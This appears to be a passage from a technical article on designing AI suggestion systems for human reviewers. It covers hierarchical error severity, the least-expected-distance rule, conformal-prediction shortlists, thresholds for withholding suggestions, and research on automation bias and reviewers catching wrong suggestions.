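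Manzoor and colleagues did test constant margins in the 2020 paper, but scored them by reciprocal rank. Every constant margin they tried ranked the right parent worse than the distance margin did. With an ordinary loss, Arborist's scoring formula beat CRIM, the best earlier method, by about four percentage points, while the full method beat it by just under six. So most of the improvement in ranking seems to come from the scoring formula. Manzoor and colleagues call the ordinary loss "a pragmatic short-term alternative" because it trains faster.

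Results on other trees are mixed. On a tree of mammals and their body parts, Arborist's suggestions were on average 3.2 links from the right parent, and CRIM's were 4.1. On a public test collection in which every link means "is a kind of", CRIM was slightly closer, with an average of 2.74 links to Arborist's 2.86, although the paper's text says Arborist performed best on every measure.

Even the best ranker in the benchmark often makes suggestions that are far from the right answer. For "flying", which Pinterest's curators had put under travel tips, its first three suggestions were aircraft, band and insects. All the methods date from 2022 or earlier, and a current language model might do much better.

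### In use at Pinterest

Pinterest then used the method to expand its tree from about 11,000 interests to about 28,000. The eight curators who had done the previous expansion by hand worked from the ranker's suggestions this time. Manzoor and colleagues report that the curators spent "∼400% less time" on each new interest, which is impossible because time can't fall by more than 100%. Elsewhere they describe the process as about 400% faster, which could mean four or five times as fast.

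The time curators needed without the ranker is also uncertain. The 2020 paper gives 5 minutes per interest, while the later paper gives 1.5. Both seem to describe the same 6,000 interests, so the manual work would have taken either 500 hours or 150. Depending on which baseline is right and what 400% means, curators needed between 18 and 75 seconds per interest with the ranker.

Any of these would be a large saving, but only compared with having no suggestions. An equally accurate ranker whose wrong guesses landed farther from the right answer might have saved nearly as much. The curators also had more practice by then, and the figure doesn't measure how many of the 17,000 new interests they put in the right place.

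Manzoor and colleagues also report that revenue from Pinterest's shopping ads rose by about 20% after the expansion, which they attribute to a signal that uses the larger tree. This is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, so changes in season, advertisers, traffic or other software could explain some or all of the increase. Even if the larger tree did raise revenue, the figure is not evidence that short error distances help, because curators could have built the same tree by hand, more slowly.

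### Choosing the nearest answer without retraining

A team that already has a model with reliable probabilities can shorten its errors without training anything. Instead of suggesting the most probable answer, the software suggests the one with the least expected distance to the right answer:

expected distance of k = Σ p(j)·d(k, j)

Here p(j) is the model's probability that j is right. Suppose a model gives "python" these probabilities in the same small tree:

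| Suggestion | Probability of being right | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.40 | 0.35 × 4 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.4 |
| Reptiles | 0.35 | 0.40 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.1 |
| Mammals | 0.25 | 0.40 × 4 + 0.35 × 2 = 2.3 |

The rule suggests Reptiles. Coding is the most likely single answer, but the two kinds of animal are more likely together, and Reptiles is close to the answer in both cases. Over 100 items like this one, the rule makes five more errors than suggesting Coding would, but saves 30 links of correction. The table includes only the most specific categories. If the software could also suggest broader ones, the rule would choose Animals, with a score of 1.8, even though the model assigns it zero probability of being right.

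If the most probable answer, i, has a probability p above one half, the rule never changes it. Switching to another answer k adds d(i, k) links when i is right. When i is wrong, the switch saves at most d(i, k) links, because the direct path from i to the right answer is never longer than the detour through k. The expected change is therefore at least p·d(i, k) − (1 − p)·d(i, k), which is positive when p is above one half. The rule can therefore reduce accuracy only on items where the model was unsure.

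The rule is much older than Arborist. Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, trace it to a 1973 textbook and note that it takes only a few lines of code. They applied it to ordinary image classifiers, measuring distance by the height of the lowest common ancestor. The rule brought the top entries of the ranked lists much closer to the right answer, with very little loss of accuracy. In many cases the first answer had a probability above one half, so the rule could only reorder the entries below it, which makes it more useful for a list than for a single suggestion.

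It also depends on *calibration*, meaning that answers given a probability of 0.40 are right about 40% of the time. If an overconfident model gave Coding 0.60 when its real chance was 0.40, the rule would leave Coding in place. A team should check calibration on held-out items before using the rule.

The rule can use the reviewer's time instead of links as the penalty for suggesting k when j is right, including the risk that the reviewer misses the error. Suppose a far error has the detection rate and repair time of system A in the earlier comparison (90% and 60 seconds), and a near error has those of system B (80% and 20 seconds). The expected penalty for each error is q·r + (1 − q)·L, where q is the detection rate, r is the repair time, and L is the loss from a missed error.

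| | Missed error costs 60 s | Missed error costs 600 s |
|---|---|---|
| Far error | 60 s | 114 s |
| Near error | 28 s | 136 s |
| Expected cost of suggesting Coding | 36 s | 68 s |
| Expected cost of suggesting Reptiles | 31 s | 80 s |

When a missed error wastes little time, the rule still suggests Reptiles. When each one wastes ten minutes, the rule goes back to Coding, because reviewers overlook near errors more often. Minimizing links in that setting would make the system worse. The detection rates here are invented, but a team can measure its own and put them into the rule without retraining the model.

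### Classifiers that learn the tree

Karthik and colleagues were responding to a series of image classifiers that use the tree during training. Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues had revived interest in this approach with *Making Better Mistakes* (2019), which showed that newer classifiers made far fewer errors than older ones, but that their errors were about as severe. The paper proposed two changes to the usual loss.

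The first splits each answer into steps down the tree, so that the probability of Reptiles becomes the probability of Animals times the probability of Reptiles given Animals. The loss gives more weight to the steps near the top, where a mistake leads further from the right answer.

The second change, *soft labels*, alters what the model should aim for. Normally the target for a picture of a python would be 100% Reptiles. With soft labels, each category's share of the target shrinks exponentially with its distance from the right answer:

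share of A ∝ e^(−β·d(A, right answer))

Distance here is the height of the lowest common ancestor divided by the height of the tree. At β = 4, the target in the small example tree is 86.7% Reptiles, 11.7% Mammals and 1.6% Coding. A smaller β spreads the target more widely, and a very large β restores the ordinary target.

Karthik and colleagues examined settings of these two methods that seemed to make errors much less severe. At those settings, the methods made about as many far errors as before and many more near ones. The additional near errors lowered the average severity because it was calculated over wrong items only.

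*H2EDL* (Liu and Zhuang, 2026) avoids that problem by having the model make a separate decision at each branch of the tree and multiplying the probabilities along the path. Each decision also comes with an estimate of how much evidence supports it. In a test on photographs of 100 aircraft variants from 30 manufacturers, when the model got the variant wrong, it still had the right manufacturer 46.2% of the time, compared with 38.9% for a standard classifier. Accuracy was statistically tied, so this is a real improvement in the kind of error the model makes. The improvement is moderate in absolute terms, since the number of photographs assigned to the wrong manufacturer falls from about 28 to about 24 in every 100.

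The standard classifier's probabilities also contain more information about manufacturers than its top answers show. If we add up the probabilities for each manufacturer's variants and choose the manufacturer with the highest total, we get the right one 77.1% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the new method. The standard classifier may therefore provide much of the benefit when combined with the least-expected-distance rule, which Liu and Zhuang did not include in their comparison.

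Another way to fix far errors afterwards is to learn where a model tends to make them. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) adds two small models to a finished classifier. The first uses the classifier's probabilities to predict whether its answer is wrong. If so, the second predicts whether the right answer is in the opposite half of the tree, for example malignant instead of benign. If the second model predicts that it is, the software switches to the most probable answer in that half. On images of skin lesions, errors between benign and malignant fell by 34.1%, and accuracy rose from 79.2% to 83.5%.

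So errors can be made shorter without reducing accuracy, at least when the original model has consistent weaknesses that a second model can learn. The improvement was smaller on prostate tissue, where such errors fell by 12.6% and only 49% of the answers flagged as wrong were wrong. The count also treats a cancer labelled benign the same as a harmless mole labelled malignant, although a doctor would not. Switching to "the opposite half" makes sense only if the tree has two main branches, and a product tree does not.

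### Being right or being close

People may prefer a system that is right more often, even if its errors are larger. *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports 16 studies in which members of the public made, rated or chose numerical predictions. In one, 250 people saw how many of the five petals on each of 35 flowers had spots, then chose one of three models to predict the number for the next flower. The most common number was five, and 61% chose the model that predicted it. Another 26% chose the model that predicted four, which has the smallest expected error, and 13% chose the one that predicted the average, 3.2. This resembles the choice between Coding and Reptiles, and most people chose the equivalent of Coding.

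In another study, one model was exactly right in six of nine trials and up to 11 units off in the rest. The other was never exactly right but had a smaller average squared error. Participants' bonuses depended on squared error, so choosing the first model earned them about six cents less on average, but 87% chose it. This is weaker evidence against minimizing distance than it looks, because the first model had the smaller average absolute error, 2.3 units against 3.2.

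People care about the size of errors. When one model was always off by one and another was exactly right twice in ten trials but otherwise off by four or eight, 92% preferred the first. But when average errors were equal, people were more willing to use a model that was sometimes exactly right. In a study where participants could rely on a model or on their own predictions, which were worse, 36% used a model that was always off by one, and 51% used a model that was right half the time and off by two otherwise. A ranker that gives up too much accuracy to make its errors smaller might therefore lose users even if it would save them time.

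These participants were choosing for a single prediction and had nothing to correct. A curator with a thousand products to process benefits each time a correction is shorter, and Dietvorst suggests that preferences may change when people consider many predictions together.

The team can make the least-expected-distance rule account for both concerns by adding a fixed penalty, c, to the distance for any wrong suggestion. In the example, the expected total is then 2.1 + 0.65c for Reptiles and 2.4 + 0.60c for Coding. Reptiles remains the better suggestion unless c is more than 6, which would mean that the team considers one additional error worse than six links of repair.

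## Choosing between one answer, a shortlist, a broader category and no suggestion

The least-expected-distance rule picks one answer to show, but software has other options when no answer has a high probability. Suppose the model gives the bedside clock with a built-in light a 45% probability of belonging in Alarm Clocks, 35% in Lamps, 15% in Wall Clocks and 5% in all other categories. The shop software could select Alarm Clocks, offer a *shortlist* (several candidate answers shown together), select the broader category Clocks, or leave the field empty.

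| What the curator sees | Chance that it includes the right answer | If it does | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm Clocks | 45% | Accept | Notice the error, then search |
| Alarm Clocks or Lamps | 80% | Compare the two and pick one | Notice that neither fits, then search |
| Clocks | 60% | Choose the kind of clock | Notice the error, then search another branch |
| Nothing | – | – | Search |

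A single answer is the fastest to accept, whether it is right or wrong. With a shortlist, the curator can often fix a mistake by picking another item. For example, Lamps is five links from Alarm Clocks in the tree but one click away in the list. Seeing two candidates also lets the curator know that the model is uncertain, but a curator who is busy comparing them may not consider that both could be wrong. A broader category is right more often than any one category inside it, but the curator still has to choose the specific category. An empty field avoids *anchoring*, the pull of an answer somebody has already seen, but the curator gets no help from the model.

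### Sizing a shortlist with conformal prediction

A shortlist of fixed length, such as the three most probable categories, is too long when the model is nearly certain and may be too short when it isn't. *Conformal prediction* varies the length so that the list includes the right answer at a rate the team chooses. It needs a *calibration set*, which is a collection of items with known answers that the model has not trained on. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, use a common version:

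1. Score each calibration item as 1 minus the probability that the model gave the right answer.
2. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest. Multiply n + 1 by the chosen rate, round up, and take the score in that position as the cutoff.
3. For a new item, list every answer for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the cutoff.

Suppose ten products have the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60, 0.72 and 0.90. For a rate of 80%, 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9, so the cutoff is the ninth score, 0.72. The software lists every category with a probability of at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28, which for the clock means Alarm Clocks and Lamps. If a product has a 90% probability for one category, the software lists only that category. For a rate of 90%, the cutoff is the tenth score, 0.90, and the clock's list also includes Wall Clocks.

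The method works because the score of a new product from the same mix as the other ten is equally likely to rank anywhere from lowest to highest among the eleven. The chance that it is among the lowest nine is 9/11, or 82%, and in those cases the list includes the right category. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor model will produce longer lists.

A rate of 95% needs at least 19 calibration items. With only ten scores, the calculation would require an eleventh, so the software would have to list every category. A list can also be empty, for example at the 80% setting if no category has a probability above 25%. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez let people choose from all the categories in that case.

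### An average over cases

The 80% is an average over all the calibration sets a team might have drawn, and the rate for one small set can be far off. With ten scores and a target of 80%, there is about a 15% chance that the lists will include the right answer less than 70% of the time. With 1,000 scores, the true rate will almost certainly be between 76% and 84%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that, because the guarantee holds at any sample size, clinicians may rely on calibration sets that are too small.

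The 80% is also an average over items. If one product in ten is rare, a shop could reach it with lists that include the right category for 85% of common products and only 35% of rare ones. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to lists that contain only one category. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) criticizes published work that treats such lists as safe to accept. These single-category lists are often more accurate than the rest, but only because the model was more confident, so a team that wants to skip reviewing them has to measure their accuracy directly.

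A reviewer still has to recognize the right answer when it is on the list. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates an expert who always spots the right answer if it is listed and someone who picks from the list at random. The expert's accuracy equals the share of lists that include the right answer, however long the lists are, but the random picker does much worse as the lists grow. Real reviewers fall somewhere between the two, so raising that share from 80% to 95%, which makes the lists longer, may make reviewers less accurate.

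### Experiments with shortlists

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial that compared conformal lists with fixed lists of three answers and with no help. The 450 participants in the main experiment each did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, or deciding what type of thing a name in a sentence referred to. Each task had 10 or 20 possible answers. Cresswell and colleagues set the conformal lists to include the right answer about as often as the lists of three, so the two differed only in that the conformal lists varied in length and were shorter on average (1.7 to 2.5 answers).

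Participants with conformal lists were moderately more accurate on all three tasks than those with lists of three. On the emotion task, their accuracy was 59.1%, compared with 55.4%. With a less refined version of the method, which produced slightly longer lists, accuracy on that task was 56.9%. Accuracy improved most on items where the conformal list had only one answer.

The lists didn't consistently save time. Participants with conformal lists were fastest on two tasks, but those with no help were fastest on the emotion task. Reading a list takes time, so a shortlist may not speed up a team's reviewers. On the emotion and name tasks, the model's first answer alone was more accurate than the participants who used its suggestions.

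*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports less favourable results, with 600 participants and a much larger set of labels. On ordinary photographs, people were less accurate with conformal lists than with the model's top answer or its top ten. On photographs blurred or covered with artificial snow and frost, where the model did much worse, conformal lists helped more than the alternatives.

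The size of the label set probably explains some of the disagreement. In Zhang and colleagues' test collection, about 7% of the ordinary photographs had conformal lists of more than 45 labels, too many for a shortlist. The top-one and top-ten displays also included the model's probabilities. A bare list doesn't show which answer is most likely, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that this leaves no well-defined best way for a person to use it. For a product tree with thousands of categories, a sensible compromise is to show the list in order of probability and cap it at what fits on the screen. The cap removes the guarantee, so the team has to measure how often the capped list includes the right answer.

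### When the right answer is missing

Letting people answer outside a shortlist can make them less accurate. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez had 2,751 people sort 1,200 distorted photographs into 16 everyday categories. Some participants had to pick from a shortlist, while others could choose "Other" and then any category. Those who had to stay on the shortlist were more accurate at every competitive setting. Participants who could leave it correctly sorted some photographs whose right category was missing from the shortlist, but they got more photographs wrong when the right category was on it.

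This is good evidence that people are poor at judging when to choose an answer outside a list, but it is a weak argument for restricting expert reviewers to the list. The participants were members of the public who were right 76.0% of the time on their own, while the classifier was right 84.8% of the time. An expert may well know more than the model. If the software accepts only listed answers, the expert can see the error when the right answer is missing but can't fix it.

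Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, measure this damage for systems that force a choice from the list. They count an item as harmed if the person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. A team can estimate the rate before launch by having people answer the calibration items unaided, then counting the items where the person was right and the list would have left out the right answer. If there are k such items among n, the method accepts a list setting only if

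(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the highest harm rate the team will tolerate.

With 99 calibration items and a 5% limit on harm, the team can accept a setting that would have harmed at most four of them. The estimate assumes that people who would be right alone are still right when the list includes the answer. Nobody can check this assumption for an individual case. Under a weaker assumption that experiments can check, the method gives only a range for the harm, often a wide one.

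In tests on the distorted photographs, every setting that shortened the lists caused some harm. The settings that made people most accurate on average also harmed more than 1% of items. So a team that tunes a forced shortlist for average accuracy alone may cause its experts to get some items wrong that they would otherwise have got right.

In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), the person proposes candidates and the software revises the list. The goal is to rarely drop a right answer the person already had, and to add right answers the person missed. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) extends this to repeated exchanges, in which the software's earlier lists can influence what the person proposes next. Proposing candidates takes the reviewer's time on every item, so this approach seems better suited to difficult diagnoses than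 to reviewing hundreds of products a day.

Designers can also set the length of the list by measuring how well people do with it. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game about containing wildfires. The software let players select only the burning squares that an AI agent scored close to the best one, and an algorithm used players' results to search for the best cutoff. Players with the narrowed choice scored about 30% higher than players without it and over 2% higher than the agent alone. The result is encouraging, but leaving the right diagnosis off a list does more harm than a slightly worse move in a game.

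### Two candidates on hard questions

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a shortlist that people were free to ignore. The questions covered factual lookups, long texts, logic puzzles, expert science and signs of deception by an AI. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, gave its two most likely answers to each question, with a short explanation of each. The researchers analysed 122 questions, all from those on which the model was least confident. The 46 participants who saw the shortlist were not experts in the subjects.

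| | Unaided | With two candidates | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 17.4 points (5.8 to 29.0) |
| Model's own answer wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 5.3 points (−2.2 to 12.7) |
| All 122 questions | 28.4% | 38.3% | 9.9 points |

The two candidates clearly helped when the model's most common answer over 20 attempts was right. When that answer was wrong, one of the candidates could still be right, but the gain was small enough to be due to chance.

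Xu and colleagues conclude that people relied too much on the model. Participants adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The 61% is a high rate of over-reliance, but the accuracy figures are weaker evidence. The two accuracy gains differ by about 12 points, and if we treat them as independent, the 95% interval for that difference runs from roughly −2 to 26, which includes zero. The study also found no overall loss where the model was wrong.

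Xu and colleagues identified 15 questions that most people answered correctly unaided but incorrectly when shown two wrong candidates. Many of these questions were tedious, and participants seemed to use a candidate as a shortcut. On 18 other questions, most people answered correctly even though both candidates were wrong, often because one was close to the right answer and easy to correct. Near errors can therefore be useful on a shortlist too. When the second candidate was right, people sometimes settled on the first and discounted the second, so order matters even in a list of two.

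### Answering with a broader category

Software can start at the most probable specific category and move up the tree until it reaches a category whose total probability meets a target such as 90%. Each category's total is the sum of the probabilities beneath it. This works well when the probability is split among categories in one branch. If a model gives a product 45% for Alarm Clocks, 30% for Wall Clocks and 20% for another kind of clock, the software can suggest Clocks, which totals 95%, and the curator only has to choose the kind.

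The method fails for the bedside clock. Clocks has only 60%, and the first category to pass 90% is Home & Garden, which is almost certainly right but too broad to be much help. Liu and Zhuang illustrate the same distinction with an aircraft that a model identifies as a Boeing 737-800 with 40% probability. The model may have assigned nearly all of the other 60% to other kinds of 737, or it may have spread it over aircraft from unrelated manufacturers. A broader answer is useful in the first situation, and a shortlist is better in the second if a few candidates stand out.

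People may also be less likely to reject a broader category, because a vague answer is harder to notice than a wrong one. A curator in a hurry could save the product under Clocks without choosing a type of clock. The software can prevent this by opening the list of clock types and leaving the final choice blank, so that the curator has less to search but can see that a choice remains.

### When to show nothing

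The software should show a suggestion if checking it is expected to cost less than working without one. Let c be the probability that the suggestion is right, v the time to check it, and E the average cost of a wrong suggestion, whether the reviewer catches it or not. Let h be the cost of handling the item with an empty field. Then the suggestion is worth showing if

v + (1 − c)·E < h, or equivalently c > 1 − (h − v)/E.

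Suppose wrong suggestions are like the far errors in the earlier example. Reviewers catch 90% of them and repair each in 60 seconds, which is also how long they take to fill in an empty field. Checking a suggestion takes 10 seconds, and a wrong category that gets through wastes 600. If reviewers always choose the right category when they search for it themselves, E is 114 seconds, as before, h is 60, and the threshold is 56%. If they choose the wrong one in 5% of those searches, E rises to 141 and h to 90, and the threshold falls to 43%. Time-consuming errors are therefore a reason to withhold suggestions mainly when reviewers are reliable without suggestions.

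Sayin and colleagues give a threshold for software that applies confident predictions automatically and sends the rest through the usual process. If a wrong prediction is K times as bad as using the usual process, the threshold is (K − 1)/(K + 1), or 80% when K is 9. This formula counts a right prediction as a gain equal to the loss from using the usual process. If the usual process also ends in a right answer, a right prediction only avoids that loss, and the threshold becomes 1 − 1/K, or 89% when K is 9. Sayin and colleagues also note that calibration matters mostly near the threshold. If the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether a 10% prediction should have been 20%.

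We can use the same calculation to compare all four displays for the bedside clock. In the table, reading the shortlist takes 15 seconds, choosing a kind of clock takes 8 seconds, and reviewers are wrong in 5% of the choices they make themselves, including choices from a list.

| Display | A wrong category costs 60 s | A wrong category costs 600 s |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm Clocks | 44 s | 88 s |
| Alarm Clocks or Lamps | 30 s | 67 s |
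| Clocks | 42 s | 89 s |
| Nothing | 63 s | 90 s |

The shortlist is best in both columns, but this depends on reviewers noticing 90% of the lists that lack the right answer. When a wrong category costs 600 seconds, the shortlist is better than an empty field only if they notice at least 68%. The adoption rates in Xu and colleagues' study suggest that some reviewers would notice less than that, so a team should measure how often its reviewers notice these lists before it adopts shortlists for costly decisions.

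Xu and colleagues also directly measured the effect of withholding suggestions, because they used the questions whose suggestions a confidence threshold would hide first. People who saw no suggestions were right 28.4% of the time, about ten percentage points less than people who saw two candidate answers. Low confidence alone was therefore a poor reason to withhold suggestions from these participants, who found the questions very hard. The study compared accuracy but not working time, and experts who do better unaided might gain less from suggestions.

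A threshold also works only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. In the larger set of 952 questions, people were right and the model wrong on 85, but a confidence threshold sent only nine of these to people. The model's average confidence in its answers to the other 76 was 70%. On the questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and recalibration can't fix that. Before a team withholds suggestions, it should check on held-out items that those below its threshold are wrong more often than those above.

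## Helping the reviewer notice a wrong suggestion

The main objection to preferring near errors is that they may be hard to notice, even if they are quick to repair. The comparison of systems A and B assumed a modest gap, with reviewers catching 90% of system A's errors and 80% of system B's. If the real gap is much wider, a ranker trained to keep its errors close to the right answer could save reviewers seconds on each repair but cause them to miss many more wrong answers.

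### Are near errors harder to notice?

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured how often experts noticed errors of different sizes. EduPanel is software that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the software's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each one from 1 to 5, and could change their own scores. Dong and colleagues had moved some of the software's scores by at least two points to create *planted errors*, which are wrong suggestions that researchers insert to measure how often reviewers catch them.

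The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, if an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a catch. They caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. They also gave a rating of 1 or 2 to 10% of the scores that were within a point of correct.

This supports the objection, but there were only 26 planted errors. Scoring a video is also partly a matter of opinion. The experts' first scores differed from the reference by 0.87 points on average, so a two-point error could look like an ordinary disagreement. Category rules give a curator a clearer basis for rejecting wall clocks.

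The 10% rate of false alarms matters more when errors are rare. If 50 of 1,000 suggestions were wrong, reviewers with these rates would catch 22 of them but also challenge 95 correct ones, so more than four in five of their challenges would be mistaken.

We can put the catch rates into the earlier cost formula. Suppose reviewers catch 29% of near errors and repair each in 20 seconds, and catch 55% of far errors and repair each in 60 seconds. A near error then costs less on average only if a missed error costs under about 105 seconds. This assumes that missed near and far errors do equal harm, which is often false. A clock listed among wall clocks will probably lose fewer sales than one listed among shirts. If a missed near error does less than about 63% of the harm of a missed far error, near errors cost less on average however much harm a missed far error does. But a near error can still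 do a lot of harm, for example when neighbouring categories have different tax rates.

There is little direct evidence on whether people notice wrong suggestions, because several experiments that vary the kind of error measure people's opinion of the system instead. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that was supposed to highlight everyone near a railway track. The plausible errors were taking longer to spot someone, and the implausible ones were losing someone already spotted, so the two kinds differed in more than plausibility. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 people an AI tool that failed on either simple or complex diagrams. People then offered about the same amount to use it, 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams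 and 25 cents after failures on complex ones. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), which addresses detection more directly, reports that people evaluating language models' answers had difficulty noticing contradictions and subtle biases, and seemed to judge the answers largely by their fluency.

### Reliable systems and inexperienced reviewers

Even specialists can rely far too much on suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy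 fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

In *Expertise modulates automation bias and sentinel behavior in human-AI collaborative diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared a reliable model with one they had deliberately trained on wrong labels. Fourteen doctors examined X-rays of newborn babies for free air in the abdomen, a surgical emergency. The table shows how often the doctors accepted a wrong suggestion.

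| Readers | Reliable model | Flawed model |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee radiologists (5) | 52% (13 of 25) | 18% (22 of 120) |
| Neonatologists (3) | 33% (5 of 15) | 8% (6 of 72) |
| Pediatric radiologists (6) | 20% (6 of 30) | 15% (21 of 144) |

Lee and colleagues conclude that a reliable model makes trainees less vigilant and a flawed one makes experts more vigilant. However, the two models were wrong on different X-rays, and the doctors didn't know there were two models. A good model's few errors are probably on difficult images, where a trainee would struggle anyway. The 52% also comes from only five X-rays. Even if we treat the 25 readings as independent, the 95% interval is about 34% to 70%.

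As a model improves and its errors become rarer, reviewers may check less carefully, and the remaining errors may be harder to see. Either effect could lower the catch rate, so a high rate measured on last year's model may be too optimistic for this year's.

Reviewers can also rely on a system too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own information. If the same shadow could mislead both the doctor and the model, their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. A general warning to distrust the system is therefore a poor way to help reviewers notice errors, because it may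 lead them to reject right suggestions as well as wrong ones.

### When the error is something missing

A suggestion can also be wrong because it leaves something out, as when a drafted hospital note omits an allergy. Nothing on the screen is wrong, so the reviewer has to think of what should be there.

An AI tool's missing marks did far more damage than its false ones in a study of ten mammogram readers by Taib, Chen and colleagues, which the radiology news site AuntMinnie reports in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers examined mammograms alone, then again at least six weeks later with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. The analysis covered 60 cases. When the tool had failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. When it had marked healthy tissue, they correctly cleared 39% of the cases, up from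 21% without it.

Eye tracking showed slightly fewer fixations per second on the cancers that the tool had missed (0.44, down from 0.47). Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that Taib and colleagues attribute the readers' misses to reduced search effort. But all the readers used the tool in the second round, when they found fewer of these cancers and cleared more healthy cases. The same results would appear if the readers had become less willing to mark anything.

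The neonatal specialists did much better with omissions. The flawed model missed free air on six X-rays, and the neonatologists and pediatric radiologists overruled it in all 54 of their readings. The trainees accepted the model's wrong answer in 5 of 30 readings. Six X-rays are too few for a firm conclusion, but the task may also explain the difference. The doctors were looking for one specific finding, so they could check an answer of "no free air", whereas a mammogram reader has to search the whole image.

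Designers can try to make omissions easier to notice by marking where information is missing. A drafted note that includes "no allergies found in the chart" gives the doctor something to verify, and a list of required items shows where the draft has a gap. Many of the other aids apply only to what the model has produced, so they do little to reveal what it left out.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

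*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help reviewers make better decisions only if they make the answer easier to check. A typical explanation highlights the words or measurements that most influenced the model, but the reviewer still has to work out whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld contrast this with software that draws a route out of a maze. A person can check the route by following the line to see whether it crosses a wall, instead of searching the maze for a way out.

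Fok and Weld sorted 29 comparisons from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The results fit the theory that explanations help when they let people verify the answer, but a little too neatly, since Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already public.

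Even a good explanation may only help the reviewer notice an error, not correct it. For example, if a suggested route through a maze crosses a wall, the reviewer can see that the route is wrong, but the maze may have another way out, which the reviewer has to look for from scratch.

In the first of five experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked 340 people to pick the right one of a maze's four exits, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Half of them also saw the AI's route, which crossed a wall whenever its answer was wrong. Seeing the route reduced over-reliance in the hardest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. It made no difference in mazes 10 squares wide or, contrary to what Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected, in those 25 squares wide.

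In later experiments, over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to follow, for example when a route was drawn instead of written out as "left, up, right". Over-reliance also fell when right answers earned more money. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. However, every wrong route in these experiments had a visible flaw, whereas a real model may give a wrong answer with a justification that looks fine.

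Even carefully designed explanations can fail to help reviewers notice wrong suggestions. Sleep technicians label each 30 seconds of a recording with a stage of sleep. In *A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022) worked with a technician to design explanations that followed the profession's scoring manual, such as boxes around the brain waves that define a stage. Nine other technicians reviewed a model's labels with and without these explanations. They noticed wrong labels no more often with the explanations, and their rate of correct revisions was about the same (16.4% with them and 15.7% without).

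Seven of the nine users still said that the system helped them review predictions, so a team can't rely on users' opinions to tell whether an aid improves detection. One technician described re-examining the recording to see whether their own reasoning was strong enough to overrule the AI. This can prevent a mistaken objection, but it can also lead a reviewer to drop a correct one.

The result fits poorly with Fok and Weld's theory, because a technician can check whether a boxed wave is really there. The effort of checking may explain the result, since a technician usually needs only five to ten seconds to label a segment and the explanation could save little time. With nine participants, the study could also have missed a small benefit.

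The neonatal study included heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the model. When the model was wrong, trainees opened the map in 54% of readings. They were right in 78% of those readings and 73% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neonatologists opened it only 15 times and were right every time. Since the doctors chose when to look, neither result shows whether the map helped.

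### Marking doubtful parts and linking claims to sources

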